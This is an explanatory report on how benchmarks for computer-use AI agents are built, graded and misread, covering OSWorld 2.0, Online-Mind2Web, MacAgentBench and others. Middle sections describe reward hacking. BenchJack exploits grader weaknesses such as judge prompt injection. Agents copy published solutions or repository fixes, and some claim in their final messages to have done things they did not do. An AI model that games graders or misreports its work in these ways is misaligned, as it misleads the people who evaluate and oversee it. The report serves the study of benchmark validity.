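The test software can also change the situation during a run. In this task, a new email that affects the claim may arrive, and the agent then has to revisit decisions it has already made. An agent that reads the inbox at step 10 and never checks it again could submit a claim that was correct only before the email arrived. In a purchasing task from the same benchmark, the manager posts a message while the agent is filling in an order form, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and naming a different supplier.

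The reimbursement documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting. A language model plays the user because paying a person to wait for questions would be expensive, and different people would answer differently. The model answers the agent's questions using only a fixed set of facts about the task.

In one visa task, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. If the agent asks about the difference, the simulated user provides a new certificate. Otherwise, the agent submits an application that will probably fail. The researchers tested the simulated user on 20 prepared situations in each of 20 tasks, and human reviewers found all of its answers reasonable. Real users are less consistent, and some would not know where to find the certificate.

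### Checkpoints and the two scores

OSWorld 2.0 gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets, such as entering the right amount on a particular expense line in the reimbursement run. It needed a different scoring system from its predecessor because a pass-or-fail grader would give a nearly correct claim the same score as a blank form. The agent can meet the checkpoints in any order, since the grader tests all of them against the final state of the computer.

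Each checkpoint has a weight, and the weights for a task add up to 1. The score for a run is:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here w is the weight of a checkpoint, and c is 1 if the final state meets the checkpoint and 0 if not. The partial score averages these scores over all the tasks, while binary completion counts only the runs that score exactly 1. The reimbursement run scores 0.76, so it counts toward the partial score but not toward binary completion.

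Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the long tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so its unfinished runs earned about 43% of the available credit on average. The original OSWorld graded tasks as pass or fail, so 20.6% is the figure to compare with the model's 83.5% on the shorter tasks in OSWorld-Verified.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. When models could take several actions per reply, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7, 49.5% to 48.9%. But Opus 4.7 finished more tasks, with a binary completion rate of 18.2% to GPT-5.5's 13.0%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts binary completion and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. Binary completion better suits someone who wants to hand over an errand without checking on it. The partial score is more useful to a developer checking whether a new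 model is making progress on tasks that no model can finish.

| | OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | April 2024 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Tasks | 369 | The same 369, repaired | 108 |
| Median time for a person | About 2 minutes | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Grading | Pass or fail | Mostly pass or fail | 27 checkpoints on average |
| Best agent at release | 12.24% | 60.76% | 20.6% completed, 54.8% partial |

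In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard on the website of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. It fully completed 44.33% of tasks (binary completion) and had a partial score of 77.67%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was second, with 39.25% and 69.56%. The best binary completion had more than doubled in five months. However, the leaderboard also has a second entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with 31.43% and 68.31%. It gives no reason for the 13-point gap in binary completion, so the higher result is best read as the top of a range.

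Developers often announce the partial score, which is always at least as high as binary completion. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score, according to a tracker run by Steel.dev, which sells browser software for agents. OpenAI also used only an "offline" subset of a later release of the benchmark. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 20.6% for Opus 4.8, and only loosely comparable with the 54.8%. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 41.7% binary completion and a partial score of 77.9%, but with modified tasks and grading.

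News reports can confuse partial scores with success rates. Simular's agent Sai earned a partial score of 73% on OSWorld 2.0, but Steel.dev lists its binary completion rate as 28.25%. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) called the 73% a success rate and concluded that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human intervention. At the binary rate, a person would have had to finish or correct more than 70% of the tasks.

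### Scripts, model judges and people

OSWorld 2.0 uses scripts to award most of the credit. A script costs little to run, grades the same work the same way every time, and can compare thousands of spreadsheet cells. But the person writing it has to anticipate every acceptable answer. For example, if a task asks the agent to join two tables and doesn't mention the header rows, the script should accept more than one result.

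When a script can't check a result, such as whether an edited image looks right, OSWorld 2.0 uses a model to grade it by answering a list of yes-or-no questions rather than giving an overall mark. This grading accounts for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

The researchers tested four candidate judges on three saved states from each of 20 tasks and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Agreement ranged from 93.0% to 98.5%, and they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed most often. An error rate of 1.5% hardly affects the partial score, but it has more effect on binary completion, where one wrong verdict can turn a success into a failure. If a run met five checkpoints graded by the judge and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would pass all five only about 93% of the time.

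The judge, Sonnet 4.6, also played the simulated user and was one of the models tested, so it might favour its own work or that of other Claude models. The yes-or-no questions and the judge's small share of the score limit the effect of any such bias, but a second judge from another company would be a useful check.

Both kinds of grader normally look only at the final state, which tells a developer little about where a failed run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also grades the steps. It divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, and model judges decide whether the agent met each one. The project drew on over 67,000 human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld, but the lower score doesn't mean the higher one was wrong, because the two tests count different things. Developers can use the subgoals to distinguish an agent that misses its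 clicks from one that makes typing errors, which need different fixes.

Final-state graders can also miss damage outside the task. OSWorld 2.0 has eight separate checks for side effects, such as publishing a password or deleting a document the user provided. The results of these checks do not affect either score, so an agent can get full marks on a task even if it does something that would anger its user.

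Human graders can judge work that has no checklist, as they did for the Remote Labor Index, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. They are most useful for validating the other graders and for judging work whose quality is partly a matter of taste.

### Copies of websites and live ones

XLANG Lab built 31 websites for OSWorld 2.0 because OSWorld had trouble with live ones. Most imitate a well-known service under another name, so that an agent that closes the tab for MailHub, the imitation of Gmail, does not open the real Gmail instead. Before a run, the test software loads the site's contents, such as the emails in an inbox, from a file. Afterwards it reads the contents back, along with any files the agent uploaded, and passes them to the grader. Several agents can use the same site at once without seeing one another's changes. Agents can also search the real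 web.

Other benchmarks use either copies of websites or live ones. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* lists WebArena and REAL among those that use copies. REAL has 112 tasks on replicas of sites such as Amazon and DoorDash. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and WebVoyager uses 15 popular live sites and a model to judge the results.

Copies of websites make comparisons fairer, because two agents tested months apart see the same pages. They also allow tasks that would have real consequences on a live site, such as buying plane tickets, where a test usually has to stop before payment. But copies leave out some of what makes real websites difficult, including sudden redesigns and systems that block bots. An agent that scores high on a copy of a booking site might still be blocked from the real one. An agent may also learn quirks of the copies that don't help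 it elsewhere.

A buyer could sensibly supplement a score from copies of websites with a few trials on the live sites that matter to them. Researchers comparing models have more reason to prefer copies, because they can repeat the test.

### Computer Agent Arena

In all of these benchmarks, researchers choose the tasks and decide in advance what counts as success. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves both to its users. A user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the computer with files, programs or websites, and types in a task. Two anonymous agents then attempt it at the same time on identical virtual machines. The user watches both, decides whether each completed the task, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals which agents they were only after the user has voted.

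The researchers collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, unsuitable tasks and very weak agents. The votes cover 12 agents and came from 1,058 users. To turn them into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength β and assumes that the probability of users preferring agent A to agent B is:

P(A beats B) = e^βA / (e^βA + e^βB)

They estimated each agent's strength from the votes and converted the best-fitting estimates to the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1167 points, and Operator was fourth with 1064. On this scale, a 103-point lead means users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 over Operator in about 64% of comparisons.

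| Agent | Elo points | Tasks that users judged correct | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 416 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 507 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 533 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 511 |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% | 110 |

The ranking follows correctness closely but not exactly. CoAct-1 completed a larger share of its tasks than Operator but ranked below it. Wang and colleagues found that correctness influenced votes the most, but that users also liked agents that corrected their own mistakes and asked for help at sensible moments. The Arena therefore measures which agent people prefer to work with, which depends on more than whether the agent completes the task.

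CoAct-1 led OSWorld-Verified with 60.76%, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude Sonnet 4 ranked higher in the Arena. CoAct-1's exact position there is uncertain because it had relatively few votes. However, the researchers found other evidence that the choice of tasks matters. They divided 1,000 of the users' tasks by whether they resembled those in OSWorld, and the agents ranked differently in the two groups. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. Improving an agent for OSWorld may therefore help less with the tasks users bring themselves.

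Paid participants made up 821 of the Arena's 1,058 users, and the tasks people invent for a paid study may differ from those they would really delegate. Elo points only compare the 12 agents with each other, so an agent can rank first without being good enough. Claude Sonnet 4 led the ranking even though users judged that it had failed nearly half of its tasks.

Users also do not always agree on whether a run was correct. When three people independently labelled 100 of the recorded runs, their agreement on correctness was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On an unfamiliar task with no answer key, a user may miss a wrong total in an expense claim that a script with the right answer would catch.

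## When does a high score overstate what an agent can do?

A score overstates an agent's ability if the agent can pass the tasks without that ability, or if the grader accepts incorrect work. In some airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a customer requests something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse. The grader passes the agent if the booking database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o.

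One of OSWorld's graders accepts wrong work. A spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom, and the user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the cells are too big to click. The grading script checks only that the zoom level has gone down. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld's tasks found that an agent could zoom out to an impractical 10% and still pass. The task is sensible, and adding a minimum zoom level to the script would fix the problem.

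Zhu and colleagues define two validity conditions for a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A benchmark can also understate ability by giving capable agents impossible tasks or failing correct work.

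### Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, OpenAI and the makers of Browser Use, an open-source web agent, had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted that such scores reflected an ability to operate websites. They tested this with a very simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the website. It succeeded at 51 of 100 randomly chosen WebVoyager tasks.

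The researchers then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. They started by checking 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a crowdsourced collection from 2023, and found that 47% no longer worked or had out-of-date reference solutions. The final set has 167 of the original tasks, 24 that the team rewrote, 34 from a related benchmark and 75 new ones. The team left out ambiguous tasks and websites with strong protection against bots, which makes the benchmark easier than the real web in one respect.

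Xue and colleagues tested six agents, starting each run on the relevant website and instructing the agent not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every run from the screenshots and the list of actions, and a third settled any disagreement. The team also developed WebJudge, a model that grades runs, and compared its verdicts with the human graders'.

| Agent | Success rate, human graders | Success rate, WebJudge | Runs on which they agreed |
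|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

Operator's score fell to 61.3% from the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Browser Use fell much further, from close to 90% to 30.0%, and did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The WebVoyager scores had made Operator and Browser Use look about equally good.

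These falls don't show that the original scores were wrong by the same amounts, because Online-Mind2Web also has harder tasks. The simple search agent completed only 22% of a sample of them. The average success rate of the six agents fell by 31.6 points from the easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, to the medium ones, and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks, so someone who only wanted help with short tasks would have seen a success rate close to OpenAI's figure.

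Grading also accounted for part of the difference. WebVoyager's model judge reads the agent's final message, in which agents sometimes claimed to have done things they hadn't. Using GPT-4o, this judge agreed with human graders 73.9% of the time on the Online-Mind2Web runs. WebJudge ignores the final message. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots, and then decides whether the agent succeeded. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it agreed with human graders on an average of 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

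WebJudge's success rates are more accurate than its individual verdicts because some of its errors cancel out. For Operator, the judge and the human graders disagreed on about 49 of the 300 runs. The two success rates imply that WebJudge marked as failures about 29 runs that people had passed, and passed about 20 that they had failed. A developer could use it to estimate an overall success rate, but a customer who wants to know whether one particular form reached its destination would need to check the form. The underlying model also affects the estimate. When WebJudge used GPT-4o instead, it gave Operator a success rate of 71.8%, ten points higher than the human graders did.

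### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

WebVoyager was not unusual. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of questions for people who build or use benchmarks. Two parts cover task validity and outcome validity, with questions such as whether the test software clears away leftovers from the previous run, whether the agent can access the correct answers, and whether the grader can tell a real answer from a list of every possible answer. A third part covers what benchmark makers should tell readers about their benchmark's weaknesses.

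The researchers applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, including OSWorld, WebArena, GAIA, τ-bench and SWE-bench. They found problems with task design in seven, problems with grading in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. They also ran experiments to measure the effect of some of the problems:

- In τ-bench's airline section, an agent that simply output all the data it had would pass 40% of the tasks.
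- WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4–5.2%, partly because its model judge accepted an empty reply to questions that had no answer.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its tests covered too few kinds of input.
- SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not keep its tests out of the agent's reach, so an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

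The size of these effects is more informative than the count of seven benchmarks out of ten. An error of up to five points in WebArena would matter when comparing two similar agents, but it would not make a poor agent look excellent. The checklist also takes points off for omissions that don't inflate scores. OSWorld lost a point because it has no program that can solve every task automatically.

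GAIA, the benchmark on which Butterfly Effect reported Manus's scores, did fairly well. Its questions specify the answer format, and the answers are hard to guess. It was also the only one of the ten to report the score of a trivial agent, in this case a search engine. Such a baseline costs little to run and would have exposed the problems with WebVoyager and τ-bench immediately. GAIA did not supply a standard harness, though, so two companies could test their agents on the same questions under different conditions.

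### Epoch AI's review of OSWorld

Readers can misunderstand what a score measures even when the task is sound and the grader is correct. For example, many people assume that OSWorld tests whether an agent can navigate a screen with a mouse. One of Epoch AI's reviewers went through all 361 tasks that testers normally use (the other eight need Google accounts), and a second checked a random sample.

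One analysis of OSWorld found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only the command line. In another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For example, one task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would probably do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model that is good at programming can write a few lines of code that change the file directly, and OSWorld's graders accept either method.

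A model's score on OSWorld can rise because it has become better at programming, even if it is no better at using a screen. Completing tasks with code is legitimate, and an employer who wants a spreadsheet filled in has no reason to object. But an employer whose staff use an old stock-control program that only works through its own windows should be careful about relying on the score.

The reviewers also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which they considered a normal rate for AI benchmarks. Some errors raise agents' scores, as in the zoom task, and others lower them. In one task, the answer key gives an average-based price as 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the grader requires a noon pick-up, which the user never mentioned.

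Other instructions were merely ambiguous. One was to align "the first textbox" on several slides, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. One reviewer thought the task was hopelessly unclear, while the other guessed the intended meaning. An agent that fails such a task may still be able to align text. Guessing what a user wants is useful in an assistant, but it's a different ability from operating the program.

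The best OSWorld scores that The Decoder reported in June 2026 were about five points apart, or roughly 18 tasks. More tasks than that have serious errors. The errors affect every model, so they don't necessarily favour the leader, but a gap this size could easily come from programming skill or better guesses about ambiguous instructions.

### BenchJack

Epoch AI's reviewers looked for mistakes that a well-meaning agent might run into. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, asked how a benchmark would hold up against an agent that tried to get the highest score without doing the work. They studied past cases of such behaviour, known as reward hacking, and sorted the underlying weaknesses into eight classes:

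| Class | Weakness in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can affect the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers during a run |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that came from the agent |
| Judge prompt injection | Text written by the agent can sway a model judge |
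| Weak string matching | The grader looks for certain words and accepts them in a wrong answer |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on test results that the agent can change |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than it needs, for example to the open internet |

The team then built BenchJack, an AI system that inspects a benchmark's code for these weaknesses and tries to exploit them under normal test conditions, using only information that a model could see during a run. BenchJack examined ten benchmarks and reported 219 flaws. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, without solving a single task. OSWorld's main flaw was that its grader relied on output the agent could change. WebArena's main flaws were that the agent could reach the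 answers and that the string matching was weak.

BenchJack's near-perfect score shows that a high score alone can't prove an agent did the work, so readers have good reason to want the logs as well. It doesn't show that the scores on OSWorld's leaderboard are false, because BenchJack searched for weaknesses with access to the benchmark's code, while an ordinary agent is trying to crop a photograph or book a car. The number of flaws is also a poor guide to their importance, since many of the 219 affected only one task each, while a single design weakness could make the whole benchmark exploitable.

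### Published answers

Records of agents' runs provide evidence that they do take such shortcuts. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of programming or research. For each run, a model judge checked whether the benchmark had left a shortcut open, whether the agent had used it, and whether the grader had given credit for the result. A run counted as misleading only if the shortcut led to unearned credit, so a run in which the agent read a hidden file but did not use it in its answer did not count.

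The highest rate of misleading passes was on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark on which a model should work out answers to scientific questions for itself. The researchers made 960 runs with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 and examined the 494 that passed. In 67.0% of those, the score was misleading, mainly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. These cases amount to about a third of all 960 runs.

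The researchers also measured how much such shortcuts were worth. They subtracted the score an agent gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.403 for the others, so G was 0.447. Only five cases had enough data to calculate G, and the values ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The value of 1.00 came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission, so the agent did not need to devise an exploit. These five cases illustrate how bad the problem can be, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

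Frontier Science had an unusually high rate of misleading runs. AutoLab's rate was similar (24 of 36 runs), but no other benchmark was above 21.7%, and on several the researchers found no misleading runs. For five benchmarks, they had selected suspicious runs in advance, so those rates are probably higher than the rates for the full benchmarks. But their judge also missed some cases. Among 53 Frontier Science runs that people labelled by hand, the judge flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied the source, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer.

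An agent can find the answer on the web while it works or remember it from its training data. In three of the 53 hand-labelled runs, the model used no tools and apparently remembered the solution. An agent can also copy the answer from the files it receives. According to Wang and colleagues, the makers of the programming model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's history.

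For computer use, there is less evidence of leaks. OSWorld's tasks and many of the files that show the finished result are public, and its virtual machines are connected to the internet, so an agent could in principle download a solution. Epoch AI rated the risk as medium but knew of no case of this happening. A developer could also train a model on the public tasks, deliberately or not, and outsiders would struggle to detect this without seeing the training data.

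Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that cutting off the internet is a good way to stop agents from looking up answers in tests that use copies of websites. It makes no sense for tests on the live web, where looking things up is part of the job. For those tests, they suggest dating the tasks and answers so that readers can tell how current they are. Neither measure removes answers that a model has already memorised, which is an argument for keeping some tasks private or writing new ones.

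### Correct work marked as failed

Some scores are too low. Dong and colleagues rechecked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The reviewers concluded that 23 of the runs (15.3%) should not have counted as failures. The agent had done the task correctly in 16 of them, and in the other seven the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control had blocked it.

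| Benchmark | Failures checked | Correct work marked as failed | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |

One WebArena task asked which of the top ten posts in a book forum recommended a single book. The agent listed the right five, but the grader failed it. In an OSWorld task about the battery level, the virtual machine had no battery information. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents ran into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs. The samples for each benchmark are small, and the true rate across all five could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. The study covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how many recorded successes were wrong.

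The OSWorld runs came from OSWorld-Verified, so these errors remained after the 2025 repairs. Correcting such verdicts might add about three points to the score of an agent that passes 80% of the tasks. The errors may also become a larger share of the remaining failures as agents improve, because a better agent completes more of the sound tasks but still fails the impossible ones.

A larger correction came from a review of WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with budgets of 15 and 25 steps, each with and without written guidance on how to do similar tasks. They then reviewed the failures by hand and changed the verdict if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements.

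| Step budget | Written guidance | Passed by automatic grader | Passed after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 49 | 58 |
| 15 | Yes | 49 | 61 |
| 25 | No | 43 | 57 |
| 25 | Yes | 51 | 63 |

The review raised the success rate by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points, typically because the automatic grader had rejected correct answers in the wrong format or missed changes to the website. It also nearly eliminated an apparent drop in performance when the agent had ten more steps without guidance. The automatic grader had recorded a fall from 49 successes to 43, but after the review the numbers were 58 and 57. Since the reviewers looked only at failures, their corrections could only raise the scores, and checking the successes might have lowered them.

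Changes to live websites can distort the score for one section of a test much more than the overall score. In OSWorld's section on the Chrome browser, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked because the websites had changed. They estimated that this lowered the section score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 points. Across all 369 tasks, 13 failures lower the score by at most 3.5 points, so someone who looked only at the overall score might not have noticed.

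### Repairs and rankings

Benchmark makers have fixed many of these faults. ServiceNow, a business software company, released WebArena-Verified, a repaired edition of WebArena. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it has audited tasks and reference answers, graders that give the same verdict every time, and numbered versions of the data. But *Web$hell* (2026) tested agents on only 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 required could not be downloaded.

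The BenchJack team had a second AI system patch the weaknesses after each round of attacks, and then BenchJack attacked again. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer cheat on any task in OSWorld or WebArena, though a different attacker might still find a way. Patching helped much less on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark. Their makers would have to redesign how the agent and the grader are separated.

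Some developers correct benchmarks themselves. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that H Company corrected 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels before testing its agent, and also changed the grading. The new grading accepts small differences in wording but is stricter about answers that merely contain the right words. These changes are reasonable, but a company that edits a benchmark should also publish its agent's score on the original, because readers can't otherwise compare the result with other agents' scores.

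Repairs also make it harder to track progress over time. Epoch AI noted that OSWorld's makers had changed about another 10% of the instructions after the major update of July 2025. If scores rise by four points between two editions, part of the rise may come from tasks that the repairs made possible. A tester can avoid this by running the old model again on the new edition, as long as its developer still offers it.

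Better grading can change who comes first. AgentRewardBench is a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs that people graded by hand, and Xue and colleagues give its success rates alongside those of the benchmarks' own graders:

| Model | WebArena, own grader | WebArena, people | VisualWebArena, own grader | VisualWebArena, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 55.1% | 23.9% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 42.3% | 17.4% | 35.9% |
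| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5% | 33.3% | 17.4% | 21.7% |

On WebArena, the automatic grader ranked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o and almost level with Claude 3.7, but human evaluators ranked it well behind both. On VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with more images, Claude scored highest with the automatic grader, while human evaluators rated GPT-4o highest. The automatic graders were too strict with all three models, but not equally so, and a buyer who relied on their scores would have chosen the wrong model for VisualWebArena's tasks.

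Lenient graders have had similar effects. In SWE-bench Verified, agents could pass about 5% of the tasks with an incorrect repair, and earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong as a result. Scores near the top were close together, so a few undeserved passes were enough to change an agent's place. On Online-Mind2Web, by contrast, Operator and Claude 3.7 came first and second whether people or any version of WebJudge did the grading. In the human grading, they led the other four agents by at least 25 points. Those four were within three points of one another, and their order changed with the grader.

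## Why do tests of the same model give different scores?

A model's score can change a great deal with the harness, even when the tasks and the grader stay the same. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 676 Mac tasks in three harnesses. The model completed 39.2% of the tasks in one, 66.9% in another and 73.7% in the third.

A score therefore applies to a whole configuration, which includes the model, the harness and its tools, the step budget, the scoring rule and the reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts).

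### MacAgentBench

The 676 tasks cover 25 applications, including Notes, Safari and the spreadsheet program Numbers. Fu and colleagues started with 169 tasks and made four variants of each. They changed details such as file names and dates and had a language model reword the instructions. An agent could take up to 50 steps, and scripts graded the result.

The three harnesses gave the model different ways to operate the Mac:

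- The simplest harness sent screenshots and carried out only mouse and keyboard actions.
- AgentS3 split the work into roles such as planning and checking. It could also run code, including AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac programs.
- OpenClaw ran on the Mac itself. It could do everything AgentS3 could, and added web search, a memory and a library of ready-made recipes for common chores.

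The researchers tested 16 models, eight of them in all three harnesses. These are the success rates of five of the eight:

| Model | Screenshots only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.6% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4% | 13.5% | 0.0% |

With screenshots only, GPT-5.4 beat Claude by 19 points. Using the OpenClaw harness raised GPT-5.4's success rate slightly but nearly doubled Claude's, and GPT-5.4 then trailed both Claude and Gemini. InternVL3.5-14B scored zero in OpenClaw because it could not write commands in the required format, so its score isn't evidence that it can't operate a Mac.

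Claude averaged 27.1 steps per task with screenshots only and 8.6 in OpenClaw. One task is to create a reminder called "Dentist follow-up" for 9:30 on a certain date. An agent limited to screenshots has to open the Reminders app, find the right button, type the title and set the date and time, while an agent with a command line can do all of this with one command.

The screenshot harness may also have suited Claude badly. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini had to write their mouse and keyboard actions as Python code, whereas Claude models in *OSWORLD 2.0* used Anthropic's own computer-use tool. With that tool, Claude might have scored higher than 39.2% on the Mac tasks, even without a command line.

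### The ready-made recipes

Each recipe in OpenClaw's library explains how to do one kind of chore, such as managing reminders, checking the weather or extracting a frame from a video. Fu and colleagues compared tasks with and without a matching recipe, leaving out unclear cases.

| Model and tasks | Screenshots only | AgentS3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with a recipe | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
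| Claude Opus 4.6, no recipe | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4, with a recipe | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no recipe | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw led mainly because of the recipes. That fits the comparison with AgentS3, which has no recipes. With Claude, OpenClaw was about five points ahead of AgentS3 on tasks with a recipe and three points behind on the others.

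The recipes explain much less of Claude's gain over screenshots. OpenClaw raised Claude's success rate by 33.5 points on tasks with a recipe and by 29.4 points on tasks without one, so most of the gain probably came from the command line and the other tools. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* reported that OpenClaw lost its advantage completely on tasks without a recipe. That was true for GPT-5.4, which scored 12 points higher on those tasks with screenshots only, but not for Claude.

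The tasks without a recipe were harder, so the fall from 89.4% to 45.6% does not measure the value of the recipes either. Claude's success rate also fell by about 40 points between the same two groups when it used only screenshots and had no recipes. A cleaner experiment would run OpenClaw on the same tasks with and without its recipes.

The choice of tasks also favoured OpenClaw. At least 15 of the 25 applications have a matching recipe in its library, and one of them, ClawHub, is a catalogue of such recipes. Before publishing, the researchers checked their grading scripts by running OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 on every task and reading the logs. This would reveal where a script had rejected correct work by that pairing, but it could miss cases where a script would reject unusual solutions from other pairings. The 73.7% is a fair result for these tasks, but the result would probably differ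 for a Mac owner with different tasks.

The same configuration can get different scores under different scoring rules. Fu and colleagues also reported pass@4, the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts, and pass^4, the share solved in all four. Claude in OpenClaw scored 85.2% on pass@4 and 58.6% on pass^4. GPT-5.4 scored nearly as high on pass@4, at 82.8%, but only 38.5% on pass^4.

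The percentages for Claude correspond to 144 and 99 of the 169 original tasks, so the four attempts were probably the four variants of each task, which differ in details and wording, rather than exact repeats. A failure on one variant could come from chance or from the change of wording. Still, a company could truthfully advertise this one configuration as solving 85.2%, 73.7% or 58.6% of the tasks.

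### Cost and reasoning effort

A small gain in accuracy can be expensive. In OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.27 per Mac task and Claude cost $1.35, or about $0.43 and $1.83 per completed task after dividing by their success rates. Gemini is better value for someone who can easily spot and redo a failed task, but Claude may be worth the extra money if failures have serious consequences.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the costs of testing nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000 in total. On Online-Mind2Web, testing GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use cost $1,577, though their success rates were only about two percentage points apart.

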